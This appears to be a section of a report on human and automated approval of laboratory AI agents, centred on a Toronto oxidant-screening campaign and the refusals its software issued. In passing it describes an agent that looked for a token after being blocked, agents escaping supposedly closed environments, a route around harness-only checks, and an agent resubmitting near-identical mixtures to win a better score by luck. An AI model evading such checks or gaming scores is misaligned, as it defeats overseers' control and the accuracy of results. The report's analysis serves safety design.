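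Another approach is to judge an action by its effects. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete anything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an approver called Caper, which saves a copy of the current state and then runs each command in a closed container. A language model reads a short report of the effects, and the system either keeps the result or restores the copy. In a test of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of the six other systems. When the harm was hidden inside a program that the command called, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%.

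This would suit an agent that analyses data or changes a database. A chemist can't restore a flask from a saved copy, so someone approving experiments would have to rely on a simulation and would miss whatever it leaves out.

### Two checks and their shared mistakes

A laboratory may want both a person and a classifier to approve an action before it runs. As with two automated checks, the gain depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose, in an invented example, that the person misses 20% of bad actions and the classifier misses 5%. The share that gets past both is

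P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(person misses, given that the classifier missed)

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of bad actions and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of bad actions get past both. If the reviewer misses 80% of the bad actions that the classifier missed, 4% get past both. If the reviewer misses all of them, 5% get past both, the same as with the classifier alone.

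Anthropic's August experiment shows some of this overlap. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only six of those 116, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would therefore have reduced the number missed from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4% of the dangerous commands.

The overlap could be worse if the person sees the classifier's verdict first, given how the radiologists responded to wrong suggestions. The laboratory could hide the verdict until the person has decided, and show the person information the classifier doesn't receive, such as a photograph of the bottle's label.

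### Who is entitled to approve

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that scientists set the goals and limits, check the results and make the high-consequence decisions. "Scientists" is too broad a category for a permission system, because a student who gets an alert at night may fully understand the experiment but have no authority to approve a change to it.

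The *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads the project, can normally approve its aims, its budget and the use of its own materials, but she can't give away a bottle that another group has reserved. For shared records, whoever is responsible for the database decides, and for patients' data the decision also depends on what the patients consented to.

Hazardous work also needs the institution's approval. In the United States, federal workplace rules for laboratories require employers to have a written chemical hygiene plan that states which operations need their prior approval. Employers must also name a chemical hygiene officer to help run the plan. A safety officer may therefore have to approve the increase from 0.2 mL to 200 mL, even if the investigator is sure it's safe.

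An *institutional biosafety committee* decides whether many experiments with engineered genes may go ahead. The NIH's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA, which bind institutions that receive its funding for such work, require the committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee must approve riskier experiments before they begin, and investigators may not modify those experiments without its approval. An agent that replaces one gene with another could therefore go beyond what the committee approved while staying within every volume and temperature limit.

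Committees approve projects, not individual commands, and they can't respond within minutes, so the laboratory has to translate their decisions into rules a program can check, such as a list of permitted organisms, genes and containment levels. A request outside those rules should go back to the committee, and the software shouldn't offer the investigator an "approve" button for it. An automated classifier has no authority of its own, so whoever decides to rely on it remains responsible for what it lets through.

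### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, but once these duties apply, having a tired student click "approve" would hardly satisfy them.

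Most laboratory agents probably fall outside the high-risk category, which covers listed uses, such as recruitment, and some safety components of regulated products. Choosing oxidants, for example, isn't a listed use. But an agent could be high-risk if it controls a safety function in regulated machinery or forms part of a medical diagnostic device.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university builds only for its own experiments should qualify. A general-purpose commercial agent doesn't become exempt or high-risk just because a chemist uses it. A company that develops an agent for research and then lets it control production would have trouble arguing that research was the agent's sole purpose.

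Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its evidence on repeated approval prompts supports it. The AI Act also leaves room for people to approve a plan or only the exceptions. The Act's research exemption does not extend to other laws, so an exempt laboratory must still follow those on chemicals, genetically modified organisms, workplace safety and personal data.

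## A laboratory campaign run within approved limits

The oxidant search in the example so far is invented, but a group at the University of Toronto has run a real one. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, dated 20 November 2026, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 measured a plate of small reactions and ranked the oxidants, within limits a researcher had approved. The paper also lists the requests the software refused during the campaign.

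### The reaction and the plate

The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine through their nitrogen atoms to make a dye, 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. The wrong oxidant, or the wrong amount of the right one, can turn the p-toluidine into something else. Chemists therefore have to judge an oxidant by how much dye forms rather than by how much p-toluidine disappears.

The agent proposed the screen using oxidants in stock, and chemists reviewed the proposal. The screen compared hydrogen peroxide, Oxone, ammonium persulfate, potassium permanganate, bleach with TEMPO, and bleach with the related additive TEMPOL. Each of the six went into four wells, in amounts from half to four times that of the p-toluidine. Four control wells brought the total to 28.

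People did all the pipetting, left the plate for 16 hours, stopped the reactions, filtered the samples and loaded them into a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and then weighs its molecules. The agent chose which well to measure next and interpreted the results. Each measurement used one injection from a well. The agent could waste samples or instrument time, but it couldn't start a reaction.

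### The approved limits and the switch

The researcher described what the campaign needed, and the agent drafted the limits, which appeared on a card for the researcher to approve or deny.

| Limit | In this campaign |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the well with the most dye |
| Metric | The dye's signal divided by that of a reference substance, added to every well in the same amount |
| Method | One fixed seven-minute procedure, because results from different procedures aren't comparable |
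| Injection volume | Normally 0.2 microlitres |
| Budget | 20 injections, later 30 |
| Wells | Only registered wells listed on the card |

The metric corrects for liquid lost during filtering, which lowers both signals equally.

After approval, the software checked each submission against the stored limits, and the agent needed no further permission. The agent had drafted its own limits, so the value of the approval depended on how carefully the researcher read the card. Compacting the conversation couldn't remove the limits, because they were also stored in a database. When a result arrived, a background program started a new turn, and the agent reread the campaign's state from the records.

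A separate switch, labelled "Agent execution", controlled whether the agent could act on its own. The researcher could turn it off at any time, and this took effect the next time the agent tried to change anything. While the switch was on, the agent could also submit single injections outside a campaign.

### Twelve refusals

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, or 2.6%.

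| Reason | Requests | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's service |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's service |

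The first refusal is the clearest evidence about safety. The agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had turned on the switch. When the software refused, the agent posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, looked for a token when it was blocked. The Toronto agent had instructions to treat a refusal as information and correct its request, which may have helped. A single case doesn't show what the agent would do if it found another way to access the instrument.

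Most of the other refusals prevented scheduling problems, such as paying twice for the same measurement. No submission used an unapproved method or exceeded the budget, so the campaign didn't test whether the software would have blocked such a submission. The team also didn't attack the checks, unlike Wang and colleagues, who attacked their own trapped-ion filter.

### Why the place of a check matters

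The *agent process* is the harness, which runs on the laboratory's server. It stopped nine of the 12 requests, and a service on the instrument's computer stopped the other three. Both run outside the model, so no argument in the model's output can get a request past them, but only the service can stop a request that reaches the instrument without going through the harness.

This can create a weakness listed in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws as *CWE-602*, in which a server relies on the program sending it requests to enforce the server's protections. Anyone who alters or bypasses that program also bypasses the protections. The remedy is to repeat each of the program's security checks on the server.

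In the Toronto system, the agent process checks the switch, the emergency stop and the approved limits. The instrument's service checks that the instrument is free, the queue has room and the method is on an approved list. By this description, a program that called the service directly couldn't run an unapproved method, but it could exceed the budget or choose a well the researcher had excluded.

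The team replies that the agent service is the only route from the laboratory server to the instrument's computer. That is a good defence as long as it remains true, but OpenAI's agents have found ways out of environments that were supposed to be closed. Checking the budget and the list of wells again in the instrument's service would protect against an overlooked route. The earlier checks would still be useful because, as MITRE points out, they give quick feedback, and a request that reaches the server when they should have stopped it may signal an attack.

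### Eight hours without a message

The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign's timeline, so nearly all of this unattended work involved no refusals. The stretch shows that the loop can run for hours without help, but it is weaker evidence that the checks would contain an agent that tried to exceed its limits while unattended.

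The plate gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures, and a third well as too poor to use for measuring the dye. Potassium permanganate gave a far higher yield than the other oxidants. The best well, E4, had the largest amount of it and reached about 30% of the theoretical yield. The best wells for Oxone and the two bleach mixtures reached only 7% to 8% of E4's result, and the team couldn't rank these three because the measurements were uncertain by about 13%. The bleach mixtures had used up nearly all the p-toluidine, so judging oxidants by how much of it they consumed would have favoured poor ones.

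Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and found it consistent with the data. The team then made a pure sample of the dye, which behaved the same way in the instrument. When they reanalysed the campaign's data with the manufacturer's software, permanganate still came first and E4 was still the best well.

These checks confirm that the agent read the data correctly, but they don't show whether the results are repeatable, because each condition had only one well. As the amount of permanganate increased, the results were 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the result in E4. The dip at the third amount might be real, or it might come from an error in preparing that well. The data therefore support the choice of permanganate much more strongly than the choice of amount.

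### Replays with a limited budget

The researcher had asked for every well to be measured, so the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent chooses wells efficiently. To test this, the team replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the archived result for each well the agent selected. They ran 23 campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections.

| Budget | Campaigns that identified E4 |
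|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 | 3 of 3 |
| 12 to 28 | 11 of 11 |

The agent typically measured E4 at about its seventh injection. In a random order, E4 would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 1st to 28th, with an average position of 14.5. Eight injections chosen at random would have an 8/28 (about 29%) chance of including E4 in each campaign, and about a 2% chance of including it in all three.

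The team estimates that finding the best well (E4) 7.5 injections earlier saves nearly two hours of instrument time, at 15 minutes per injection. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign. But the laboratory saves this time only if it stops soon after finding E4, and the agent usually went on to use its remaining budget on other oxidants. The agent also couldn't identify E4 as the best well until it had ruled out the alternatives.

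Random order is an easy standard to beat, because the agent knew which oxidant was in each row and that the amounts increased from left to right. A simple rule could use the same information by measuring one column of the six oxidants in plate order, then finishing the row with the best result. On the published data, this rule would reach E4 at the fifth injection if it started with the largest amount, and at the ninth if it started with any other. The agent's result, the seventh injection, is in the same range, so the replays don't show that choosing wells on this plate requires a language model.

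The budget also affected how the agent searched. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and didn't measure E4 until the 21st. It did this despite being told to minimise injections, but it was also told to find the best amount of every oxidant, which requires broad coverage. The team ran only one campaign with this budget, so the pattern needs confirmation.

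In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that information about a budget changes how an agent behaves, in this case when searching the web. Agents allowed up to 100 searches per question, but given no running count, made about 14 on average. When the researchers added a count of the searches left, one model's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. A laboratory should therefore choose the budget as carefully as the objective, and state whether it wants the best condition quickly or a map of the whole plate.

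All these results concern efficiency. An agent that finds the best well sooner isn't any less likely to exceed its limits.

### A stronger comparison

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, compared the same model with Bayesian optimisation, the standard method that the Toronto study left out. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, a robot mixed three food dyes with water to match the light absorption of a target mixture. Each method had one campaign of 48 mixtures for each of three targets.

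| Target | Mixtures needed by the agent | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 |

The agent's lead may come partly from how each method started. The optimiser's first 12 mixtures were random, while the agent began with five informative ones: equal parts of all the liquids, then each liquid alone. On the second target, the optimiser took longer but ended with the closer match. Each target had only one campaign, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

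The experiment also shows how an agent can waste resources without breaking a limit. Once the agent judged that the remaining error was measurement noise, it kept submitting almost identical mixtures to get a better score by luck, although such a score would not mean the mixture was better. In one campaign it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. The agent had to submit something because it had no tool for ending a campaign early, and a stopping rule would have saved the materials.

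### Gaps in the Toronto system

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new figure went into the campaign record outside the approval step. Nobody exceeded their authority, since the researcher wanted the change, but this means a limit could be altered without the approval card. According to the paper, the agent can't change its own limits, but a laboratory that copies the design should test this. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it didn't need the increase.

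The budget also didn't count the 11 single injections the agent made before the researcher approved the campaign, or the one solvent blank the instrument ran while the team developed the method. Together with the campaign's 20, these make 32 injections, more than even the raised limit. The campaign stayed within its budget as defined, but a budget meant to protect a scarce sample has to count every injection from that sample.

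Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so there is no evidence from physical operation that it works. It is designed to refuse new submissions and prevent new results from restarting the agent, but to let a measurement already under way finish. Waiting for a seven-minute measurement to finish is reasonable, but the same design would be inadequate if a reactor were overheating.

The system has no check for chemical hazards, and the team suggests adding an agent called El Agente Seguro to provide one. The gap mattered little in this campaign because people prepared every reaction and stopped it before the agent took its first measurement. It will matter more in the next stage, in which the agent is to choose new reaction conditions for an operator or a machine to prepare. The team also wants to connect the system to La Agente Óptima, the optimisation agent built by Müller and colleagues,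 and to automated synthesis, so that an agent's decisions would start new reactions as well as new measurements.
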